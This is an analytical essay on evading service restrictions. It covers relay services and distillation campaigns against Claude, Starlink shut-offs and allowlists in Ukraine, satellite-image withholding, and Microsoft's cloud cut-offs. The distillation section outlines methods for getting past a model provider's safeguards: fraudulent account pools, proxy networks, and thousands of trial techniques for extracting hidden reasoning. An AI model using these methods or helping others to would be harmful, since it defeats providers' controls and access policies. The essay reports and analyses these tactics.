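A permitted user can email Claude's answers to someone who isn't allowed to use it. The permitted user passes all the provider's checks, and the provider can't see what happens to the answers afterwards. Its contract can forbid forwarding, but it has little chance of detecting a single forwarded message. This takes almost no effort if the barred person has a few questions and a friend abroad. It is far too slow for a programmer who needs hundreds of answers a day, unless somebody automates the forwarding, which amounts to running a small transfer station, or relay service.

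According to Anthropic, two Chinese labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, automated the evasion of its restrictions without telling their customers. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models and presented Claude's answers to users as Kimi's. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude.

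One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests from an IT worker handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. The requests included working passwords for a government database.

These users hadn't tried to evade Anthropic's restrictions, which still failed to keep Claude from them. They thought they were using a Chinese model and exposed secrets to an American company. Anthropic competes with both labs, so its account deserves some caution. But if it's right, a security agency has good reason not to trust a model when it can't trace where its requests go.

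### Distillation

All these routes stop working once the provider finds and closes the account. But a lab that has distilled a model, by training its own model on the original's answers, no longer needs the original. AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller, more efficient versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that someone who distils a model without permission can copy its abilities without its safeguards.

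Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic's September report accused seven labs, including Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and the phone maker Xiaomi. The table shows how many exchanges (a request and its answer) Anthropic attributed to each lab.

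| Lab | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
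| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The total rose from about 16 million exchanges to about 190 million. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the labs didn't use every exchange for training. Alibaba, for instance, also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure.

Bans don't seem to have stopped Alibaba. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two senators on 10 June of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September count therefore either came after 5 June or went undetected at first.

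OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February memo to a congressional committee. It complained of "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News International, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees using third-party routers to hide where their requests came from.

The US government largely agrees with the American companies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that the agencies estimated these companies had extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the Chinese companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The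 agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies, so their findings aren't fully independent confirmation.

Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Distillers particularly want the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, so Claude now gives only a summary of it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal the full reasoning. These measures don't require Anthropic to know who the customer is, but they have to work nearly every time. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that succeeded in a larger campaign.

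Fable's safeguards are the best evidence that a restriction can work. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic reports that the safeguards made the attempts less effective and Z.ai gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because they thought their safeguards were weaker, so Z.ai could still get some of what it wanted. If only one company strengthens its safeguards, those trying to copy its models may mostly switch to its competitors' models.

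Anthropic hasn't seen any distillation attempts against the Mythos models, which aren't available to the public. An allowlist therefore seems to protect a model better than checks on one that anyone can buy, though outsiders gained access to the first Mythos model in April.

### Moving to another model

The simplest way to get around a refusal is to use something else, as the Beijing founder did after losing Claude Code. Someone refused by every American provider can download an open-weight model and use it without further checks. The main drawbacks are the difference in quality and the hardware needed to run a large model.

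That difference seemed to be shrinking in summer 2026. *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that Z.ai was closing in on American companies in cybersecurity. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described similar progress more generally in July. A provider can do little about this except keep its own models ahead.

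Distillation makes substitution easier for everyone. If a Chinese lab trains an open-weight model on Claude's answers, a person who has never had a Claude account can download it and get some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic could then close all the lab's accounts without affecting that person.

### Are the Chinese labs slowing down?

In late November 2026 Reuters reported the first substantial evidence that the restrictions were delaying Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but hadn't, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

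DeepSeek's researchers were also worried about losing access to distillation. In October they estimated internally that losing it entirely could leave them nine months behind the best American models, up from three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

Chinese labs were losing access to computing power at the same time. They had been renting American chips in other countries without importing them. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that would give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

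Z.ai's launch could slip into 2027. Moonshot expected that losing all foreign computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 until mid-2027. It had already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

The evidence so far is modest. Z.ai's missed date is the only delay that had already happened, and a single anonymous source linked it to distillation safeguards. The other delays are forecasts, some of which assume a complete cut-off. AI models often arrive late for ordinary technical reasons, and labs would rather blame Washington than their own engineers. Still, DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate for internal use, so they had less reason to exaggerate.

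The effects of the two policies will also be hard to separate. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so a chip shortage could make the harvested answers less useful. It also thinks people have wrongly taken Chinese progress as proof that chip controls don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. The delays would fit this argument, but Z.ai can still release new models. On 23 November it launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed the new model matched others around three or four times larger.

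Even if DeepSeek's estimate is right, losing distillation would delay it by only another three to six months. That delay could help the members of Project Glasswing, who need time to repair their software, but it would make little difference to a government that wants to keep a capability from China's military permanently.

### What a leaky restriction can still do

Denying a capability altogether is the hardest aim to achieve, because a spy with one important question may need only one working account. No restriction on a publicly sold model seems to have come close to achieving it. Uren thinks the June export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models. An allowlist comes closer to full denial, at least until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities.

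Making access harder is a more realistic aim, although casual users in China may pay less for Claude than Americans do. Restrictions mainly hinder people who need reliability, secrecy or a very large number of answers. A lab that needs many answers has to keep replacing banned accounts. An army could hardly build a command system on accounts that might be banned without warning, especially if a stranger's server could read every request and substitute a weaker model.

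Governments could deter evasion much more strongly by penalising the companies themselves. Anthropic has suggested this, pointing out that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. Uren notes that the Trump administration prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

A provider may also refuse service because it doesn't want to take part in what a customer is doing. Evasion matters much less for this aim. If an armed group switches to an open-weight model, the refusal may not prevent any violence, but the provider is no longer helping. A bookseller could reasonably refuse to sell a bomb-making manual for the same reason, even if the buyer could find it in a library.

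This defence depends on the provider seriously trying to find barred customers. Anthropic didn't know that Moonshot was sending it requests from someone who probably worked with the Chinese military, so it's less to blame than a company that knowingly signed a contract with that person. But Anthropic has earned a lot from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It now knows that Chinese labs forward such requests, so it will have a weaker excuse if it keeps taking their money.

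## What satellite shutdowns in wartime show

The American company SpaceX has never officially sold its Starlink satellite internet service in Russia. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how Russian troops in occupied Ukraine got around this by using terminals that smugglers had brought through third countries and front men had registered. People in China use much the same tricks to reach Claude. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected the Russian troops' terminals and kept serving Ukraine. This is the fullest test so far of a company controlling access by place and by user during a war.

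### How the network recognises a terminal

A Starlink terminal is a dish that exchanges radio signals with satellites passing overhead. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells, and a satellite aims a beam at each cell it serves. The network therefore needs each terminal's position, which the terminal finds with a built-in receiver. If a terminal reported a position hundreds of kilometres from its real one, the satellite would aim the beam at the wrong place and the connection would fail. The network can also calculate a terminal's speed from its changing position.

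Each terminal has its own identification number, which SpaceX links to a customer's account. A VPN can hide a Starlink user's location from a website, but not the dish's location from the satellite. SpaceX can therefore cut off a single terminal, every terminal in a geographic cell, or every terminal moving faster than a certain speed, without knowing who is using it.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

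In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. A year later, Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk reported that Musk had ordered SpaceX to disable Starlink there. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated it in the area. He said the Ukrainian government had made an emergency request for coverage all the way to Sevastopol, and that he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune adds that he was apparently consulting both Ukrainian and US officials at the time.

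Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Snopes (2023) notes that CNN and The Washington Post also corrected their reports, while The New York Times read Musk's reply as a tacit admission that he had meant to disrupt the attack. Refusing to extend a service is milder than withdrawing one that soldiers already rely on, but Musk still decided whether another country's navy could carry out an operation.

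Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints a Reuters investigation based partly on accounts from three people who knew of the order. They said that around 30 September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. The three people thought Musk feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a nuclear attack.

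SpaceX called Reuters' report of the shutdown "inaccurate" but didn't identify an error. Four months earlier, Musk had promised that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals" (Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Reuters' account seems more likely to be right, because people who knew of the order and people who lost service near the front described the same outage. The claim that the outage caused the encirclement of Beryslav to fail is weaker, because officers have a motive to blame the failure on a lost connection, and Ukraine did eventually take both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

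Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. At the time, users couldn't tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service. A customer who doesn't know the cause can't object or ask for an exception.

SpaceX restricted how Starlink could be used as well as where. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken unspecified steps to prevent this.

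### The speed limit and the allowlist

Russia was using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023, according to Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026). In late 2025 Russian units began mounting terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that wants more Western investment in Ukraine's defences, describes the effect in *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 km. With Starlink, operators could steer such drones by live video into vehicles up to 100 km behind the front, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect. On 26 January 2026 a larger drone with a terminal circled over Kyiv for several hours.

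Around 1 February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX first imposed a speed limit. It disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. The type of drone seen over Kyiv reportedly flies at 150 to 200 km/h. SpaceX could act quickly because it didn't need to know whose terminal it was. But the limit didn't affect the dishes in Russian trenches and command posts.

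Ukraine used an allowlist for Starlink terminals. Under a Cabinet resolution described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, only registered terminals would work in the country. The ministry compiled the list and SpaceX enforced it. Soldiers registered through a military network and businesses through a government website. Civilians had to visit an office with an identity document and a tax number, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*.

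The first list contained every terminal submitted by the end of 3 February. On the evening of 4 February, Russian terminals began failing along the front. The next day Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the listed terminals were working and the Russian ones weren't.

Neither SpaceX nor Ukraine could have done this alone, because SpaceX could see a dish near the front but not which army was using it, and Ukraine knew its own units but couldn't disconnect anyone.

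### How much it hurt Russia

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, called the result a "disaster" for Russia and wrote that assaults had stopped in many areas. His ministry had run the operation, and Fedorov later listed it as his top achievement in office, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Russian commentators also reported trouble, including a Moscow politician who complained of "a hellish mess". Their complaints are better evidence because they had no reason to flatter Ukraine, though some wanted Moscow to build its own system and so had a reason to exaggerate. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, claimed that 12 Russian soldiers died when their own side fired on them after losing contact, but TWZ couldn't verify this.

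Kolomychenko, writing for the think tank Carnegie, expected a more limited effect. Russian troops still had military radios and fibre-optic cables, so she predicted slower communication and poorer coordination but no collapse of command.

Much of Ukraine's apparent territorial gain after the shutdown may have been a correction to the map. AFP's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) found that Ukraine recaptured 201 square kilometres in five days the following week, and linked this to the shutdown. Ukraine and military analysts agreed that Russia had held 72 of those square kilometres, but the other 129 were areas that Russia only claimed to hold. Gwara Media quotes a Ukrainian soldier who laughed at the news because his side had already held some of the villages for two months.

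In the first four months of 2026, Russia advanced by an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day, compared with 9.8 a year earlier. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026) reports that ISW's analysts named the loss of Starlink as one possible cause of the slowdown, alongside Ukrainian counterattacks and the Kremlin's own restrictions on messaging apps. Russia's advance had already been slowing since November, before SpaceX acted.

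The cut-off probably hurt the long-range drone strikes that had prompted it the most. Rubikon, the Russian unit responsible for many of them, stopped publishing the locations of its strikes after 4 February. ISW took this as a sign that the unit was struggling, though Rubikon could have had other reasons for secrecy.

### Ukrainians caught by the allowlist

Some Ukrainian military terminals also stopped working because nobody had registered them yet. In *How to complete Starlink verification*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners to wait up to 48 hours. Owners had no way to check whether a terminal was on the list. Civilians couldn't register online for security reasons, and queues formed early in the morning at offices running on backup power after Russian strikes.

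The ministry included how to appeal against a block in its list of questions, and answered that this was a security matter and that it would give details later. An emergency can excuse a missing appeals process for a few days. Two days without internet is tolerable if it stops attacks on buses and trains, but much less so for a unit under fire. Still, an owner who was wrongly cut off because of the list could fix the problem by showing a clerk the dish and some papers.

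### How Russia got terminals back onto the list

Since February, Russian intelligence has paid people in Ukraine to register Starlink terminals for it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) lists several cases. In late June, Ukraine's security service reported eight suspected agents who had registered terminals in their own names. On 24 July, it announced that a network in Kyiv had used fake passports and an unwitting postal worker to activate 76 terminals.

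The largest case came a day later, when officers detained a man in Dnipro on suspicion of registering more than 1,000 terminals. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains russian agent in Dnipro*, he found the work through a Telegram channel offering "easy money". He registered the first terminal himself, then used other people's personal data at post offices. In August the service detained another suspect over 27 terminals in Izium, near the front (Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026)). The service tends to publicise its successes, and outsiders can't tell how many schemes it has missed.

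These schemes resemble the trade in verified Claude accounts but are far more dangerous for the people involved, because Ukraine charges suspects with treason, which can mean life in prison. Investigators who find a false registration can have that terminal blocked, so the Russian unit then needs another dish or another registration.

Russia also looked for substitutes. ISW expected it to need at least six months to recreate some of what it had lost, partly by relaying signals between drones. As a longer-term substitute, Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Katola (2026), in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*, reports that Ukraine has named 49 firms behind the project, 23 of which face no sanctions from Ukraine's allies.

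### The speed limit that slowed Ukraine

Ukrainian drones had escaped the February speed limit because they could use Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that Starshield terminals on drones were losing their connection above 160 km/h. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again the day after. The limit disrupted attacks on Russian forces and slowed the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down incoming Russian drones.

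Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). President Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high energy prices before the midterm elections and had been pressing Ukraine to stop them. A senior US official said that "no such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether somebody else in the White House made it. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the officials' accounts support him.

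The 161 km/h limit on Ukraine's Starshield links lasted ten days. It returned in November, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). By then the Pentagon's inspector general had declined a request from senators of both parties to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine (*Pentagon watchdog refuses bipartisan Senate request to probe Ukraine Starlink outages*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine as senators demand to know* (Bellini, 2026) reports that senators were still asking who had given the order.

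Lutnick signed his letter to Anthropic, but in this case the customer lost part of a service in wartime and couldn't find out who had made the decision, let alone argue with them. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, describe militaries looking for alternatives as a result.

The episode also shows how easily the same kind of restriction can help a country and later hinder it. In February a speed limit protected Ukraine from Russian drones, but in October one made it harder for Ukraine to shoot them down.

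### Satellite images and GPS

The US government had already cut Ukraine off from another satellite service. In March 2025, days after Trump and President Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, it suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system that shares commercial satellite images the government had bought. The company Maxar supplied the images, but the government made the decision. It restored access within about a week, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire.

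The US government has a more general power over American imaging companies, because they need a Commerce Department licence to operate their satellites. For many companies, the licence lets the department limit what they photograph or sell when national security or foreign policy requires it, a power known as "shutter control". Since 2020 the rules have exempted satellites whose images are much the same as those available from foreign companies, which makes sense because an enemy could buy the foreign images. The government has often preferred gentler methods. In 2001, for instance, it bought exclusive rights to an American satellite's pictures of the war in Afghanistan.

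The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in March the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked it to. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that this covered images dating back to 9 March and that Planet could still release some case by case. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted access to images of parts of the region, though it said the government hadn't contacted it.

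Planet had a choice on paper. But it needs a government licence and has large government contracts, so refusing could have been expensive.

The restriction also made it harder to check what the US military was doing. Journalists had used satellite images to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. They concluded that an American missile was probably responsible, and a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), even the earlier two-week delay slowed such work. A government that can ask companies to withhold images may do so to hide its troops from an enemy, to hide its mistakes from the public, or both.

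The bluntest example is GPS, the American satellite positioning system. Until May 2000 the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors, but there weren't enough of them during the 1991 Gulf War. Many American soldiers carried civilian receivers instead, and the military had to switch the errors off to help them.

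Civilians found a way to correct the errors too. A receiver at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby, and the US Coast Guard set up a network that did this for ships. One part of the government was therefore paying to remove errors that another part was adding. President Clinton ended the practice, and officials said they could instead deny the signal in a particular region if necessary.

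These cases differ in who decided, and in whether that person or body admitted it at the time.

| Case | Who decided | Acknowledged at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Musk | No, only a year later |
| Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters' sources | No, and SpaceX disputes the report |
| Ukraine's allowlist, 2026 | Ukraine's government, with SpaceX | Yes |
| Starshield limits, 2026 | Someone in the White House, according to officials | No |
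| Ukraine's access to images, 2025 | US government | Yes |
| Middle East images, 2026 | Planet Labs, at the US government's request | Yes |
| GPS errors, until 2000 | US government | Yes |

Musk made two of the three unacknowledged decisions, if Reuters' sources are right about Kherson. Someone in the White House apparently made the third. Ukrainian officials had to phone Washington to ask what was happening in both the Kherson and Starshield cases. Ukraine's allowlist was the only wartime cut-off here with public instructions for people it might wrongly affect.

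### Can the company become a lawful target?

In October 2022, a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. After the February cut-off, the Russian television presenter Vladimir Solovyov suggested attacking Starlink's satellites or the factories that make its terminals.

The main rules on what an army may attack are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which both Russia and Ukraine have joined. An army may attack an object if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A dish used to guide artillery clearly qualifies, and a satellite carrying the same traffic probably does too. They qualify because they serve an army, whether or not the company cuts off the other side. If SpaceX served both armies equally, each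 might have a right to attack the satellites the other was using.

People have stronger protection than objects. A civilian becomes a lawful target only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (2009) sets three conditions: the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or cause death or destruction, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. Refusing to help an army doesn't meet these conditions, so Musk's refusal to extend coverage to Sevastopol didn't make him a direct participant on Russia's side.

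The February cut-off is a harder case because SpaceX's staff, at Ukraine's request, disabled equipment that Russian units were using in combat. They could argue that they were only ending unauthorised use of their own service. That argument is fairly good for a rule that covers a whole country, but it would be much weaker if an engineer disconnected one particular drone during an attack because a Ukrainian officer had asked.

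Even when a target is lawful, an army must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of attacking it, and Ukrainian hospitals and schools also use Starlink. Striking an office in California would also be an attack on the United States, which would raise separate questions under the UN Charter.

A 1907 treaty deals directly with communications companies. It lets a neutral country's companies carry messages for both sides, but requires any restrictions to apply to both sides equally. Read strictly, this rule would conflict with SpaceX's treatment of Russia. The United States holds that a neutral country may favour the victim of an illegal attack. Even if that view is wrong, Russia's complaint would be against the US government, and SpaceX's employees would still be civilians.

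The same reasoning should apply to AI. If an army uses a hosted model to choose targets, its enemy might lawfully attack the data centre running the model, depending on the danger to civilians. Banning the enemy from using the model would make little difference to that risk. A provider could better protect its civilian customers by running the army's copy on separate computers.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

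SpaceX had several advantages that an AI provider lacks. A dish must be where its user is, and the satellite has to locate it, but a request to Claude works just as well when routed through a computer in Singapore. Several Russian soldiers can share one registered dish only if they are close to it or run a link from it, while a single transfer station can relay requests from customers all over China.

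Satellite dishes are also physical objects that someone has to buy, smuggle and carry to the front. Ukraine could ask people to bring theirs to an office. An AI provider can make a list of accounts, but people can create a new account far more easily than they can get a new dish.

Speed gave SpaceX an unusually simple way to recognise a dangerous use, because a terminal moving at 150 km/h isn't serving a fixed site such as a clinic. But SpaceX couldn't use speed to tell an attacking drone from one sent to intercept it. AI providers have no sign as simple, though they can read a request and see that it is about aiming a mortar. SpaceX can't read most of the traffic it carries because it is encrypted.

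The allowlist depended on a government that knew its own army and wanted to help. In Yemen or Sudan, an AI provider would first have to decide which government, if any, to trust with the list. Ukraine also accepted that every Starlink user in the country had to register. Khimich argues that a service open to large numbers of civilians can't reliably keep out military users, so someone has to restrict the civilians or accept the risk. Few AI providers would want to require registration across a whole country, and users could avoid it by faking their location.

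Russia also had no good replacement for Starlink on the day it lost access. A military unit that lost access to Claude could switch to an open-weight model the same day if it had already installed one, and would lose only the advantages Claude had over that model.

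## What cloud service cut-offs show

A cloud company resembles an AI provider more closely than SpaceX does. Its customers use its computers and software over the internet without needing a satellite dish, and they often rent AI models from it too. In 2025 Microsoft switched off services for an Israeli intelligence unit and an Indian oil refiner, and press reports alleged that it did the same to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). A newspaper investigation prompted the Israeli cut-off, EU sanctions prompted the refiner's, and US sanctions prompted the alleged cut-off of the prosecutor.

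### Israel's defence ministry

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints a later Guardian article, reports that a Dutch data centre held up to 8,000 terabytes of these recordings. Sources in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour".

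Microsoft (2025) had already reported in May that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it can't see what customers do on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds. These limits don't explain why it missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own machines.

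Microsoft missed them partly because it had promised not to open customers' files in this kind of investigation. Its second inquiry, by the law firm Covington & Burling, therefore used only Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether a file contains a phone call or a payroll. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told staff that the records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. He also thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain itself.

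The second inquiry probably succeeded because The Guardian had told Microsoft where to look. Microsoft's staff in Israel may also have withheld information from headquarters. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that headquarters investigated a claim that managers in Israel hadn't been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of the Israeli office left in May 2026. Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees employees with foreign security clearances, who presumably can't legally tell headquarters everything they know.

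On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services. It continued to supply the ministry with other software and protect Israel against cyberattacks, and nobody outside the ministry seems to have lost a service. Microsoft could make such a narrow cut-off because the ministry was openly a customer, with subscriptions that Microsoft could switch off one at a time.

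It's much less clear whether the cut-off helped Palestinians. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Microsoft may therefore have switched off storage that was already empty. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Globes cited estimates that, by May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

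Google and Amazon had already signed Project Nimbus, a large cloud contract with Israel, in 2021. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*, The Guardian found that the contract forbids them to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. Both companies deny evading legal obligations. If the unit did move its recordings to Amazon under that contract, Microsoft is no longer involved in the surveillance, but Amazon has less power to stop it than Microsoft had.

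Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show it was using the disabled services properly. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that the inquiry never examined the ministry's data. This weakens the findings, because the evidence was consistent with the accusation but did not prove it. But if Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation, hospitals could not safely store patient records with it.

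### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk large fines, and the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

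Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, which is not quite the same as denying that it had cut off Khan. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court during "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but did not say who had disconnected him.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive in Britain, went further when MPs questioned him in February 2026. He told them that ending Khan's service was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Martin Wrigley MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result. Milward answered, "We did", adding that the court can switch its own users on and off. The court has declined to comment.

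Both versions could be partly true. Microsoft might have told the court that it could no longer legally serve Khan, and the court's own staff, with little choice, might then have closed his account.

The sanctions applied to Khan whatever he used his email for, so nobody had to show that he had misused it. The cut-off affected only one account, but the sanctions behind it also led contractors and charities to reduce their work for the court because they feared American penalties. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, published by Justice Info, cites a Reuters report that the court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it.

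Microsoft later changed its policy and did not cut off four more ICC officials when Trump sanctioned them, according to The Forward. *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a heise online article, may explain why. It cites a German magazine's report that lawyers had found a way for Microsoft to comply with sanctions without closing accounts. In the lawyers' view, Microsoft supplies only a technical platform, and the customer decides which of its employees may use it.

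This is convenient for Microsoft, because it leaves the difficult decision to the customer. No court seems to have tested it. It also wouldn't help if the United States sanctioned the ICC as a whole, as Trump was reportedly considering in September 2025.

The ICC confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, from a German state-owned company. But it still uses other Microsoft services. The prosecutor's office also manages its evidence with software from several American firms, and moving evidence for war crimes trials to another system is much harder than replacing office software. One of the firms, Relativity in Chicago, signed a five-year contract worth $2.5 million in 2022.

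### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union extended its sanctions over the war in Ukraine to Nayara Energy, an Indian company backed by the Russian oil producer Rosneft. Nayara runs India's second-largest single-site refinery. By 28 July Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara, and Nayara was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences" (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Its employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary email (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

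The refinery was cutting production at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions, not the loss of email, caused those problems.

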